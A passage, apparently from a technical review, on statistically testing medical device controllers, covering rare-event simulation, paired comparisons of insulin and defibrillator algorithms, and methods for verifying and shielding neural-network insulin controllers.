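The program uses an importance function to identify promising states, and *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls finding a good one a well-known difficulty. For insulin delivery, glucose alone is a poor choice because a patient at 110 mg/dL with six units of insulin still under the skin may be in far more danger than one at 85 with none. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) finds earlier automatic methods ineffective when a failure depends on unlikely timing, and derives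 importance functions that take timers into account. Efficiency also depends heavily on where the tester places the levels, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026).

Splitting can miss a high-risk group of patients at the first stage. If the lows occur mainly in a type of patient that makes up 1 in 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 nights contain none. All later runs descend from those nights, so adding copies at later stages can't bring in the missing patients. Repeating the whole procedure with new patients gives another chance to include them and shows how much the estimates vary.

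### Searches on neural controllers

Falsification, importance sampling and splitting can all treat a neural controller as a black box, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply any of them to a neural controller in a medical device. *DiabAgent* (2026) comes closest in its choice of scenarios. Its 212 simulated tasks cover 32 hand-designed combinations of events that make glucose hard to control. In one combination, the patient takes insulin for a meal, the meal is cancelled, and physical activity follows. A fixed list includes only dangers that somebody has already thought of, but scenarios like these would be good starting points for an optimiser.

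Engineers have searched for such failures more in cars and laboratory machines than in medical devices. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) looks for failures of a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, a standard problem in the ARCH-COMP competition for tools that do this kind of search. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) tests a neural controller that steers a car around obstacles and notes that failures are often very hard to find when the network is well trained.

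A newer approach uses a large language model as the optimiser. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) give the model the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of earlier runs, and the moment at which each run came closest to a violation. On the 2025 ARCH-COMP problems, some of which have neural controllers, the model needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements. For six requirements, it typically found a violation on the first simulation. An ordinary optimiser has no information about where to begin, but a language model can infer from the word "throttle" how to make a car exceed a speed limit. It might similarly infer that insulin without dinner is dangerous. It is not yet known whether it would also find failures that are peculiar to one network and that ordinary medical knowledge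 does not suggest.

### Acting on what the search finds

Developers need to check that a counterexample could happen in a real patient before acting on it, because an optimiser easily finds failures that occur only where the patient model is unrealistic. When O'Kelly and colleagues first tried to generate patients from the simulator's small cohorts, about 40% of the million virtual patients became dangerously hypoglycaemic without any insulin or food. A search over that population would have found failures immediately, but they would have revealed nothing about the controller.

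If the counterexample is plausible, the developers can repair the controller, for example by adding the rule that glucose must pass a minimum level before insulin resumes. They should then rerun the old counterexample and start a new search, since a change that removes one failure may create another, especially if it involves retraining a network.

When developers cannot find an acceptable fix for failures in a particular group of patients, they can exclude that group from using the device. This works only if clinics can identify those patients. Clinics can easily check a minimum body weight, but not a combination of two insulin sensitivities. Exclusion also changes the patient distribution, so the final statistical test has to sample from the remaining patients.

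If a failure survives both steps, its probability should be estimated, because its importance depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does. A brief low on 1 night in 10,000 may be acceptable if the device prevents many more lows than it causes. The counterexample should not be counted as a random run in that estimate, because the optimiser was searching for failures when it found it. It can show where to concentrate the runs in importance sampling, which then weights them to account for how rare such nights are.

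## Comparing a new controller with an old one on the same simulated patients

Whether an insulin controller prevents more lows than it causes depends on what the patient would use instead, often an older controller. A simulator can compare the two directly. The program draws a patient and a night, simulates the night with the old controller, then resets everything and simulates the same night with the new one. Dinner, insulin sensitivity and every sensor error are the same both times, so any difference in glucose comes from the controllers.

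A trial on people cannot compare two controllers on the same patient under identical conditions. Someone who needs a defibrillator gets only one implant. Insulin trials come closer with a crossover design, in which each participant uses both controllers in random order, but the second session starts from a different glucose level and after a different night's sleep. Most of these trials are also small. Rodrigues and colleagues describe one that compared two controllers designed to cope with exercise. Participants spent 1.3% of a 12-hour session below 70 mg/dL with one controller and 2.5% with the other, but two equally good controllers would show a difference at least that large 46% of the time.

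### Why only the differing nights count

A simulated night on which both controllers pass, or both fail, favours neither of them. The difference between their failure probabilities is therefore b − c, where b is the probability that only the old controller fails and c is the probability that only the new one does. If the tester wants a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the new controller better and a 95% chance of detecting a real improvement, the number of paired nights is roughly

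n = 10.8 (b + c) / (b − c)²

If each controller is tested on separate patients, the two controllers' overall failure probabilities replace b and c. Suppose the old controller fails on 100 nights in 100,000 and the new one on 60. The middle columns of the table show nights per 100,000.

| Design | Both fail | Only the old one fails | Only the new one fails | Nights needed per controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
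| Separate patients | – | – | – | about 108,000 |
| Same patients, moderate overlap | 30 | 70 | 30 | about 68,000 |
| Same patients, large overlap | 50 | 50 | 10 | about 41,000 |

Testing both controllers on the same simulated patients saves more runs when the controllers tend to fail on the same nights. Some shared failures are likely, since a patient who is very sensitive to insulin and has overestimated the carbohydrates in dinner is difficult for any controller. With separate patients, one controller may get more of these nights by chance, and the test needs extra runs to average that out.

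The comparison uses only the nights on which the two controllers' results differ. If the controllers have equal failure probabilities, each of these nights is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose 20 nights differ and the new controller does better on 15 of them. If the failure probabilities were equal, it would do better on 15 or more only 2.1% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of an improvement. In the last row of the table, it takes about 33,000 pairs to produce 20 differing nights.

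Simulating the same night under both controllers requires a separate stream of random numbers for each source of randomness. If a single stream determined both the sensor errors and whether an alarm wakes the patient, a low-glucose alarm that went off only under the old controller would use up an extra random number and change every later sensor error in that run. Some events should still differ between the runs, because a patient who gets up to eat sugar under one controller may have no reason to under the other.

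Pairing also makes the comparison less sensitive to some errors in the simulator. If simulated insulin disappears too fast, both controllers look safer than they are, but the better one may still fail less often. The comparison becomes unreliable when the error helps one controller more than the other, as it can when developers trained only one of them in that simulator. Even when the comparison is reliable, a controller that fails half as often as a very bad predecessor may still far exceed the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 nights, so the new controller also needs to be tested against that limit.

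Comparisons on simulated patients sometimes agree with comparisons on real ones. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a simulated trial in which model predictive control (MPC) outperformed PID control. They also cite a randomised crossover study that found the same order in people, with time in range at 74.4% for MPC and 63.7% for PID. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly in the crossover study, so the agreement concerns average control and not dangerous lows.

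### Repeating the RIGHT trial on simulated hearts

Yang and colleagues used statistical model checking to repeat a real comparison of two defibrillators. These devices have to distinguish two kinds of fast heartbeat. Ventricular tachycardia starts in the lower chambers of the heart, can kill, and needs treatment. Supraventricular tachycardia starts above them and is not fatal, so treating it with a shock or rapid pacing is inappropriate.

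The manufacturer Guidant expected its newer algorithm, Rhythm ID, to have a 25% lower risk of inappropriate therapy than the algorithms of its competitor Medtronic. It set up the Rhythm ID Goes Head to Head Trial (RIGHT) to confirm this and used the 25% figure to calculate how many patients it needed. The expected difference strongly affects a trial's cost, because halving it quadruples the number of patients needed.

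RIGHT enrolled 1,962 patients and followed them for 18 months on average. Inappropriate therapy occurred in 246 of the 985 patients with Guidant devices and 187 of the 977 with Medtronic devices. The risk was 34% higher with Guidant's device (confidence interval 11% to 62%), although the trial was designed on the assumption that it would be lower.

Yang and colleagues simulated the heart with timed automata, simple machines that move between a few states when their clocks reach set values. Some generate the heart's electrical signals, and others conduct them from the upper chambers to the lower ones. Two more switch the upper and lower chambers separately between normal rhythm and tachycardia. The model has 68 parameters, and the program draws each independently from a normal distribution based on the medical literature. As with insulin sensitivities, independent draws can combine values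 that rarely occur together in real people.

Each simulated patient received both algorithms. The program used the true state of the simulated heart to determine whether a therapy was appropriate. In RIGHT, three physicians had to judge this from the segments the devices recorded, and they discarded a recording unless at least two of them agreed.

A simulated patient counted as a win for Medtronic if only Guidant's algorithm gave inappropriate therapy, as a win for Guidant if only Medtronic's did, and otherwise as a tie. The statistical model checker UPPAAL SMC used a sequential test to compare the probabilities of the two kinds of win. After 582 simulations, the test showed with 95% confidence that Guidant's algorithm was more likely to give inappropriate therapy. RIGHT had found a difference in the same direction.

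UPPAAL SMC runs more simulations than the paired comparison needs. At each step it simulates two separate patients, and checks whether Guidant wins with one and whether Medtronic wins with the other. Running both checks on each patient would save up to half of the simulations.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two devices by the time until the first inappropriate therapy, the average of that time in groups of 25 patients, and the hazard ratio, the ratio of their risks at each moment. Medtronic's device did better on all three. The group comparison amounts to 582 small trials, with 14,550 simulated patients in all.

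This agreement with RIGHT is weaker evidence for the simulator than it seems. RIGHT's result had been public since 2012, nine years before the simulation, and a random guess would have matched its direction half the time. Yang and colleagues tested only the direction, so they have no simulated figure to compare with the 34%.

They also did not have the devices' actual software. They used versions of the two algorithms from an earlier simulated trial of the same devices, which Jiang, a co-author of the 2021 study, published with other colleagues in 2016. That group had reconstructed the algorithms from published descriptions. Any mistake in the reconstruction therefore affects both studies, and the later one is not an independent check on the earlier one.

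A bigger problem is that Yang and colleagues simulated only dual-chamber devices, which sense both the upper and lower chambers of the heart. In RIGHT, the difference in inappropriate therapy was confined to single-chamber devices, although 952 patients had dual-chamber ones. The simulation therefore found a clear difference in the group where the real trial had not. Both results could be right if the true difference between dual-chamber devices is too small to detect in 952 patients, but then the simulation has not reproduced the finding that made RIGHT notable.

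The comparisons of the chance of inappropriate therapy, the time to the first inappropriate therapy and the group averages all ended after exactly 582 steps, which is also odd. The length of a sequential test depends on how the random results turn out and how many of them are ties. Ties should be much rarer between the average times of two groups than between single patients who either do or do not receive inappropriate therapy. Yang and colleagues do not explain the identical counts, and they give no count for the hazard ratio.

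The simulated runs were also short, at a million milliseconds each, or about 17 minutes. Yang and colleagues shortened the stretches of normal rhythm, which they say make up 99% of a patient's time. Even if the model had skipped normal rhythm entirely, a run would represent only about 28 hours of a patient's life, compared with 18 months in RIGHT.

The approach could still be useful before a trial, as a cheap way to find wrong assumptions. If a simulation with the real device software had favoured Medtronic before RIGHT enrolled anyone, Guidant would have had a reason to question the 25% figure. The simulator would be more trustworthy if it predicted details that nobody knew yet. In RIGHT, for example, most of the difference between the devices occurred at heart rates below 175 beats per minute, which a good heart model might have predicted.

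### A neural network that imitates an older controller

The University of Virginia's neural controller, the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, was meant to dose exactly as the university's original model predictive controller does, so the relevant question is whether the two behave alike rather than which is better.

According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the developers began by training the network on about 4.5 million simulated days of the original controller at work, with varied physiology and behaviour. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 1.3 billion examples. Rodrigues and colleagues mention no paired safety test on simulated patients. Such a test would have been easy to add, since the developers already had a simulator and both controllers. They would have needed to draw new patients and nights, run both controllers on each, and count the nights on which only the network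 failed.

The trial in people came next, with fifteen adults at a hotel. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives the design. Each participant used both controllers in random order, each for 18 hours of a 20-hour session, with the same meals and activities both times. The second session could follow immediately or up to 28 days later.

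Rodrigues and colleagues estimated that time in range differed by only 0.63 percentage points between the network and the original controller, after adjusting for the glucose level at the start of each session. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.88% with the network and 1.79% with the original. The network took 1.4 milliseconds to compute a dose, and the original took 8.3 milliseconds.

These results cannot establish that the network is as safe as the original. According to the registration, the study was too small for a formal test of noninferiority, which checks whether the network is worse by no more than a set margin. Nobody had a serious adverse event, but fifteen sessions without one only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance per session is below about 18%. The organisers also excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis, or blood sugar low enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness, in the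 past year. That is sensible for a first trial, but it leaves out the people most likely to expose a problem.

In the most informative comparison, one controller was in charge while the other ran in the background, receiving the same inputs and computing the dose it would have given. This pairs the controllers' decisions exactly, but not their effects on the patient. The doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Over 18 hours, the differences add up to at most 0.56 units, and to much less if some were positive and others negative. But the average does not show when the differences occurred. A network that matched the original for 17 hours and then gave half a unit too much within an hour would have nearly the same average.

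### The miniature version

AIDANET's much smaller network also replaced a model predictive controller. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a trial in which six adults spent seven days on their usual care and seven on AIDANET while living normally. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual care.

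Usual care meant the participants' own commercial systems, so this trial did not compare the network with the algorithm it replaced. It also mixed three ways of handling meals. AIDANET ran without meal announcements for five of the seven days, with carbohydrate counting for one day and with a simplified meal dose for one day. If each patient counts as one run, six patients without a serious adverse event give an upper limit of 39% on the weekly chance of one.

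In the retrospective analysis, 99% of the miniature network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's, which is evidence that the two match. How reassuring this is depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose the system doses every five minutes, or 96 times in an eight-hour night. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.0317 and +0.0317 units, their total over the night will typically be about 0.2 units. If the network instead gives 0.0317 units too much every time, the total is 3 units, which could be dangerous for many people. Nothing suggests that AIDANET has such a bias, but the 99% figure alone does not rule it out. The average signed error, added up over each night, would be more useful.

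At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% amounts to about three doses a day, and the percentage doesn't show how much these doses differ from the original controller's. Rodrigues and colleagues report that none of the deviations occurred when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. But agreement is probably easiest there, because a sensible controller gives no insulin at that level. The insulin that causes low glucose is usually given an hour or two earlier, while glucose is still normal or high.

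Comparing doses on recorded data is also limited because the recorded glucose does not respond to the network's doses. In a closed loop, a slightly larger dose lowers glucose, and the network then receives readings that the original controller would not have produced. This feedback usually helps, since lower readings lead to less insulin. But if the network behaves badly in some situation that the original avoids, only a closed-loop comparison can reveal it. Paired simulation allows this comparison because each controller treats its own copy of the patient, so glucose in the two copies can diverge during the night.

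### How much of the old evidence applies to the copy

If a copy computed the same dose as the original for every possible input, all the evidence about the original would apply to it. A neural network only approximates the original, and testers have compared the two on a limited set of inputs. Even then, a paired test can transfer some of the evidence, because

p<sub>new</sub> ≤ p<sub>old</sub> + c

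where c is again the probability that only the new controller fails. Suppose years of use have shown that the original fails on at most 1 night in 2,000. The requirement of 1 in 1,000 then leaves another 1 in 2,000 for c. To support that with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 5,990 paired nights without one on which only the copy fails. Splitting the 5% error equally between the two claims raises the number of pairs to about 7,380.

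That is more than the 2,995 failure-free nights the copy would need if the tester ignored the original. The advantage is that p<sub>old</sub> can come from real patients, so only c depends on the simulator. Model error can still make c too small, for instance if the simulator never produces the kind of sensor fault that the copy handles badly.

The Virginia network imitates an algorithm that the University of Virginia describes as experimental. Control-IQ, the university's approved system, uses a different algorithm. The trial's participants used Control-IQ in their daily lives, but its safety record does not carry over to the network.

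A faithful copy of a controller also reproduces its mistakes. Kumar's search, for example, found sensor errors that led a controller to resume insulin while glucose was low. A network trained to imitate that controller would learn to do the same, and a paired test would count every such night as agreement. Developers should therefore also run the copy on cases where the original is known to fail, and check whether it meets the safety requirement.

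If a change makes the network better than the original, the evidence collected for the original no longer covers it. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming Added to Existing Control* describes a crossover trial, with a planned enrolment of 16, that compares AIDANET with a version containing an extra meal-dose module trained by reinforcement learning. Because the module is supposed to change the doses, the modified controller can't be judged by its agreement with the old version and has to pass the safety test on its own results.

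## Testing a neural controller

A neural controller that no longer matches an older one has to pass the safety test on its own results, but the same statistics apply. The program uses only the doses the controller outputs, so 2,995 failure-free nights support the same claim about a network with thousands of weights as about a three-term formula.

Even with sound statistics, it is hard to predict what a neural controller will do on nights unlike the tested ones. The controller can also fit the simulator it was trained in so closely that a good result there is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

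### Calling the network during a run

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) gave this way of testing a network its name. The method starts with a Markov decision process, in which the probability of failure depends on the actions the controller chooses. During a run, the checker sends the current state to the network, receives an action, draws the outcome at random and repeats. Because the network supplies every action, only the outcomes are random, and ordinary statistical model checking applies.

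Sometimes a network returns an action that is impossible in the current state. Gros and colleagues record such a run as stalled instead of substituting the network's next choice, because they want to measure how good the network is. The equivalent for an insulin pump would be a negative dose, or one larger than the pump can deliver, and a simulator that silently corrected it would hide the controller's fault.

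Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, tested networks that steer a car around a track on a grid. At each step there is a 20% chance that the car slips and the network's action has no effect. They estimated the probability of success from every square of the track. They then raised the chance of slipping to 50% without retraining, and used exhaustive model checking to find the best result any controller could achieve under those conditions. The network came close to that result only near the finish line, so the extra slipping did not fully explain its failures elsewhere. Someone testing an insulin controller could likewise double the sensor errors. Nobody knows the best possible controller for that problem, but the results of an older controller on the same nights would give a reference.

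The networks were quick to test. Each call took 1 to 4 milliseconds, and the networks needed fewer runs than a hand-written controller for the same track because their results varied less.

In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) tested a walking robot whose neural network has two layers of 400 neurons, too large for the exhaustive verification tools of the time. Each question took at most about 160 runs on average, partly because the strictest success rate they tested for was 98%. Their procedure recomputes a Clopper-Pearson bound after each batch of runs and stops when the bound is good enough. Budde and colleagues found this kind of rechecking unsound, so a medical test should use the same approach but fix the number of runs beforehand.

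*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method of Gros and colleagues requires an executable formal model, which their tool reads in the modelling language JANI. For insulin simulators, which are ordinary programs, a simple loop that calls the simulator and the network in turn is enough. For models already written in a checker's own language, Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani built an interface that lets UPPAAL SMC query networks in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library (*Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC*, 2026). They intended it for transport and industrial automation, but the heart model of Yang and colleagues runs in the same checker, so the interface should make it possible to test a neural defibrillator algorithm on that model.

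### Between the tested points

An engineer who knows how a PID controller responds at 200 mg/dL can calculate how it will respond at 300, because the same few coefficients apply. That calculation isn't reliable for a neural network, which may use a different formula at 300. In a common design, each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and above the threshold its output rises in a straight line. Together, the neurons divide the possible inputs into a great many regions, each with its own formula for the dose that no designer chose. The test nights may never include inputs from some of these regions.

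This makes the result harder to extend to a new age group or a different sensor, but it doesn't weaken the bound on the failure probability, which already allows for rare situations that the sample missed. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that when a program learns its rules from data, the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

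The car experiments show that a network can have a good average score and still fail on part of a track. On one track, the network's average score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, while its chance of reaching the finish from an area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always began training at the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper half. Both problems were obvious on a map of success probabilities but did not show in the training scores.

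A tester could make a similar map for insulin, with ten levels of insulin sensitivity along one side and ten dinner sizes along the other. To support the 0.1% limit separately in all 100 cells, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing any of them, the tester would need 7,598 failure-free nights per cell, or about 760,000 in total. A looser limit would be enough to show developers where the network needs more training. Any nights they use this way become training data and can't count in the final test.

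### A high score on the wrong target

Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, which usually differs from the safety requirement. Gros and colleagues gave their car 100 points for finishing and deducted 20 to 50 for a crash. They chose these values because the network learned well with them. With a harsher penalty, it learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with a milder one it learned to crash quickly. An insulin network could similarly learn to give hardly any insulin if the penalty for low blood sugar is too large.

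Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this problem with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including glucose control. They trained each network on the flawed reward and judged it by the true one. Their flawed reward for glucose measures the same general goal as the true reward, but by a different standard. This mistake is easy to make in medicine, where "good control" has several reasonable definitions.

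A standard glucose risk index illustrates the danger. Many insulin researchers build their rewards on it, according to *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*. For a glucose level G in mg/dL, the index is

risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)<sup>1.084</sup> − 5.381)]<sup>2</sup>

This gives 22.5 at 50 mg/dL and 22.4 at 250 mg/dL. A network that minimises the index therefore treats an hour at 50 as about as bad as an hour at 250, although 50 needs immediate attention and 250 is an unwelcome but common result of a large meal. One published reward adds a heavy penalty at 40 mg/dL and below, but still penalises the range from 40 to 70 too lightly. The paper on the safety limiter reshaped the reward in that range for this reason.

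Statistical model checking can expose a controller that earns a high reward but violates the safety property, because the test is based on the property rather than the reward. This protection depends on someone writing the property independently of the training objective. If the developers also train the network on the property's robustness, any mistake in the property affects both the training and the test.

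### When training and testing share patients

If a team trains a neural network to dose insulin on the ten simulated adults in a standard cohort, the network's doses can come to depend on the simulator's errors and on traits those ten happen to share, such as similar absorption speeds.

The team then trains 20 variants with different rewards and network sizes, runs each on the same ten adults and keeps the best. No weights change at this stage, but the variant that performs best may have done so partly by luck. If all 20 variants fail on 0.2% of nights, twice the limit, and each is tested for 1,000 nights, there is a 94% chance that at least one has no failures in the test (assuming that their failures are independent).

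Finally, the team tests the chosen network on the ten adults over new nights, with new meals and sensor errors. The team used the same patients and equations to develop the network, so the test can't reveal a weakness that appears only in other patients or under other equations.

If the simulator can generate new patients, the team should train the network on one set, compare variants on another, and test on a third. This shows whether the network has merely adapted to particular patients. It will not reveal errors that all the simulated patients share, such as a wrong equation for insulin absorption.

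Because of those errors, the tester should also run the controller on a second simulator, preferably one with a different origin. Simglucose and the simulator of Kwon and colleagues are both based on the UVA/Padova model, so moving a type 1 controller from one to the other would leave many assumptions unchanged. A Hovorka model would be a better second simulator for a controller trained on UVA/Padova patients. If the controller passes on one simulator and fails on the other, its safety depends on something that differs between the two models, but the tester doesn't know which simulator is right.

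In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan used a simpler way to separate the controller's model from the simulated patient. Their controller forecasts glucose with a neural network, and in one experiment a different network simulated the patient, so the controller didn't have a perfect forecast. However, both networks learned from the same records of 17 patients, and the researchers had removed every night on which a patient needed sugar to treat low blood glucose. The simulated patient therefore probably couldn't reproduce those nights, which matter most.

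The last precaution is to use the final test only once. With a patient generator, someone outside the team can choose a random seed after the developers hand over the finished weights. That seed determines all the test patients and nights. If the developers study a failed test to repair the controller, the next version needs a new seed.

### One training patient, nine test patients

Kwon and colleagues measured how much worse a network can perform on patients it was not trained on. They compared eight methods of safe reinforcement learning, which are designed to keep a penalty below a limit during training. They trained each network on one simulated patient for five million steps, then ran it for seven simulated days on nine others of the same age group and diabetes type.

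Seven of the eight methods kept the training patient in range for 83% to 89% of the time and the new patients for 74% to 78%, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth, projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), reached only 37% on its training patient and 39% on the new patients. It had failed to learn, but a tester who looked only at the gap between training and test patients would have judged it the most reliable of the eight.

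A network trained on one patient cannot learn how much people differ, so a large gap is likely. Kwon and colleagues chose this design to represent a setting with very little data. A network trained on hundreds of varied patients should lose less, so the gap of 8 to 13 points is better evidence that the problem exists than of its usual size.

The task was also easier than full automatic insulin delivery in some ways. The networks recommended meal-sized insulin doses and food, while background insulin stayed fixed. They received the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and the simulated patients always followed the advice except when a few built-in safety checks overrode it. All the test patients came from the same simulator as the training patient, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen with real people.

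### What a shield restored

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a safety layer that checks the network's proposals while the device runs. Their predictive shield takes the most likely insulin doses, combines each with every possible meal size, and uses a second network to forecast two hours of glucose for each combination. The shield makes a combination less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. Below 60 mg/dL, it shifts the system from insulin towards sugar.

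The largest gain in time in range was 14 percentage points, for simulated type 2 patients with a pump. In type 1 diabetes, the average gain was 6 points. The researchers also tried a simpler shield with fixed rules, such as withholding meal-sized insulin doses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. The table shows the type 1 results for two of the better training methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lag. Low events are glucose levels below 70 mg/dL, and high events are levels above 180 mg/dL.

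| Method | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | none | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag | fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag | predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Kwon and colleagues prefer the predictive shield because it gives better control overall, but the fixed rules do better on a safety requirement about lows. In type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules led to fewer low events than the predictive shield with all eight training methods, though also to many more highs. The lowest rate of low events there with either shield was 1.8%, far above 1 in 1,000, although these events are milder than the ones in the overnight requirement.

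The predictive shield barely helped PCPO, and in type 1 diabetes it didn't help another method, CUP. One reason is that the shield lowers the probability of a dangerous action but can't forbid it. The mildest penalty in the study divides the odds of an action by about 148. If a badly trained network gives a dangerous dose a probability of 99.9% and a safe one 0.1%, it will still choose the dangerous dose 87% of the time after that penalty.

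The shield also depends on its forecasts. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the probability of a forecast being too high by more than a margin ε is at most α, an action that the shield permits keeps glucose above the limit with a probability of at least 1 − α. They use a margin of 10 mg/dL, the distance between 70 and 80, which is about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. But on an unseen test set, the average error was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes and 13 mg/dL for adults. If a seemingly safe forecast of 82 mg/dL is 30 too high, the real value is 52. The proof's assumption therefore looks doubtful for the patients who most need protection, although the proof itself is correct.

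The statistical test should therefore include the shield as part of the controller. This can be slow. In the same evaluation, the predictive shield increased the running time from 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds.

### Checks that cover every input

Forecasting networks can get insulin's effect wrong, which is a more basic mistake than being off by 30 mg/dL. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked whether a network's glucose forecast always falls when insulin rises and everything else stays the same. Networks they trained in the standard way on real patient data made accurate forecasts but broke this rule.

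The network can learn that insulin raises glucose because meals are often missing from its training data or recorded unreliably. People take large doses of insulin just before they eat, and the meal then raises their glucose. Without a reliable record of the meal, the insulin appears to cause the rise. This error barely reduces accuracy on ordinary days, when insulin and food arrive together. In a controller that uses the forecast to choose a dose, it could lead to more insulin for a patient whose glucose is already low. Kushner and colleagues also found a way to train networks whose forecasts follow the rule that insulin lowers glucose, with little loss of accuracy.

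Random runs might never hit the inputs that trigger such a mistake. A formal check covers every input within a chosen range by turning the network into a set of constraints. Dutta and colleagues describe the usual translation. Let z be a neuron's input and F its output, which should equal z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The constraints are

F ≥ z,  F ≤ z + Mv,  F ≥ 0,  F ≤ M(1 − v)

where M is a large constant and v is either 0 or 1. If v is 0, the constraints force F to equal z. If v is 1, they force F to be zero. A solver can then search for two inputs that differ only in their insulin, where the one with more insulin leads to a higher forecast. If no such pair exists, the rule holds throughout the range. The difficulty grows quickly with size, since 16 neurons have up to 65,536 combinations of on and off, and each additional neuron doubles the number.

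Similar checks would be useful for a network that outputs doses directly. A tester could find out whether the dose ever falls when glucose rises and all other inputs stay the same, or how large a sensor error must be to change the dose by half a unit. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* describes FANNet, a tool that performs the second type of check on networks in general. It finds how much noise a network tolerates and which patterns of noise cause errors.

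Unlike these checks, reachability analysis follows the patient through the night. It starts with a range of conditions, such as glucose between 100 and 140 mg/dL and up to two units of active insulin, and calculates every dose the network could give. It then calculates a range that includes every possible state of the body five minutes later, and repeats both steps from there. If glucose stays above 54 mg/dL in all of these ranges, no run from those starting conditions can violate the overnight requirement. The tester doesn't need to assume how likely each condition is.

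Reachability analysis has to calculate ranges that are slightly too wide, and the excess builds up at each step. The overnight scenario has more than 130 decisions, so by 3 am the range may include dangerous glucose levels that no actual run could reach. The proof then fails even if the controller is safe. Reachability analysis is more promising for short periods, such as the two hours after a dose, while statistical model checking can cover the whole night.

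### Dose limits outside the network

The simplest protection is a fixed limit between the network and the pump. In the design with the safety limiter, the network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, which a formula converts into an infusion rate of 5e<sup>4(a − 1)</sup> units per minute. Without the limiter, the pump would deliver 5 units a minute at a = 1. If the network got stuck there for five minutes, the patient would receive 25 units, more than half of what an average adult in the clinical data of Resalat and colleagues used in a day. At a = −1 the rate is still about 0.1 units an hour, so the network alone cannot stop the insulin completely.

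That design forecasts glucose and rejects any sequence of doses predicted to take it below 54 mg/dL. If it rejects every sequence, a separate safety controller takes over. On simulated adults, time in range was 72.5%, about 2.5 percentage points higher than with the baseline controller, and severe highs and lows did not become more common. Because the forecasts come from another network, this check can fail in the same ways as the predictive shield.

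A limit that uses no forecast is easier to trust. For example, a few lines of code could cap the insulin delivered in any hour. An engineer can prove that the code enforces this cap for every possible output of the network, without a simulator or a patient distribution. The proof doesn't show that the capped amount is safe, because a dose that is harmless for one person may be dangerous for another. A cap low enough to protect the most sensitive patient would leave many others with high glucose after meals.

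Safety rules can also cause harm. The fixed-rule shield of Kwon and colleagues forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 mg/dL and little insulin is active. Sometimes the dose was so large that glucose fell too far, and the shield then called for food, which raised glucose again. A rule that can only reduce insulin avoids this cycle, but too little insulin is also dangerous.

### Controllers that keep learning

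If a controller continues to learn after its release, each update produces an untested version. Even a small change to the weights can alter the doses in situations the new data didn't include. Kwon and colleagues note that methods that adapt to a new task by learning online may break the safety limits while they adapt.

Testing each version is feasible if all wearers share one network and the manufacturer updates it every week. Under the schedule that assigns half of the remaining error allowance to each new version, testing a year of weekly updates requires about 1.1 million failure-free simulated nights. At one second per night, that takes 13 days of computing.

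Testing is harder if each device learns from its own wearer. With 100,000 wearers and weekly updates, there would be 5.2 million versions a year to test. The usual test would also be unsuitable, because it averages over the whole patient distribution and each version treats only one person. The tester would instead have to sample simulated patients who resemble that wearer, using what can be inferred about the wearer's physiology from the device's records.

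An alternative is to test the learning procedure. Each run would cover several months of a simulated patient's life while the controller updates itself, and the run would fail if any night failed. The tester would need a new limit for this longer period. The simulated patients would also have to change as real people do, for instance through illness, weight gain or puberty. A model that repeats the same daily cycle would give the controller little to adapt to.

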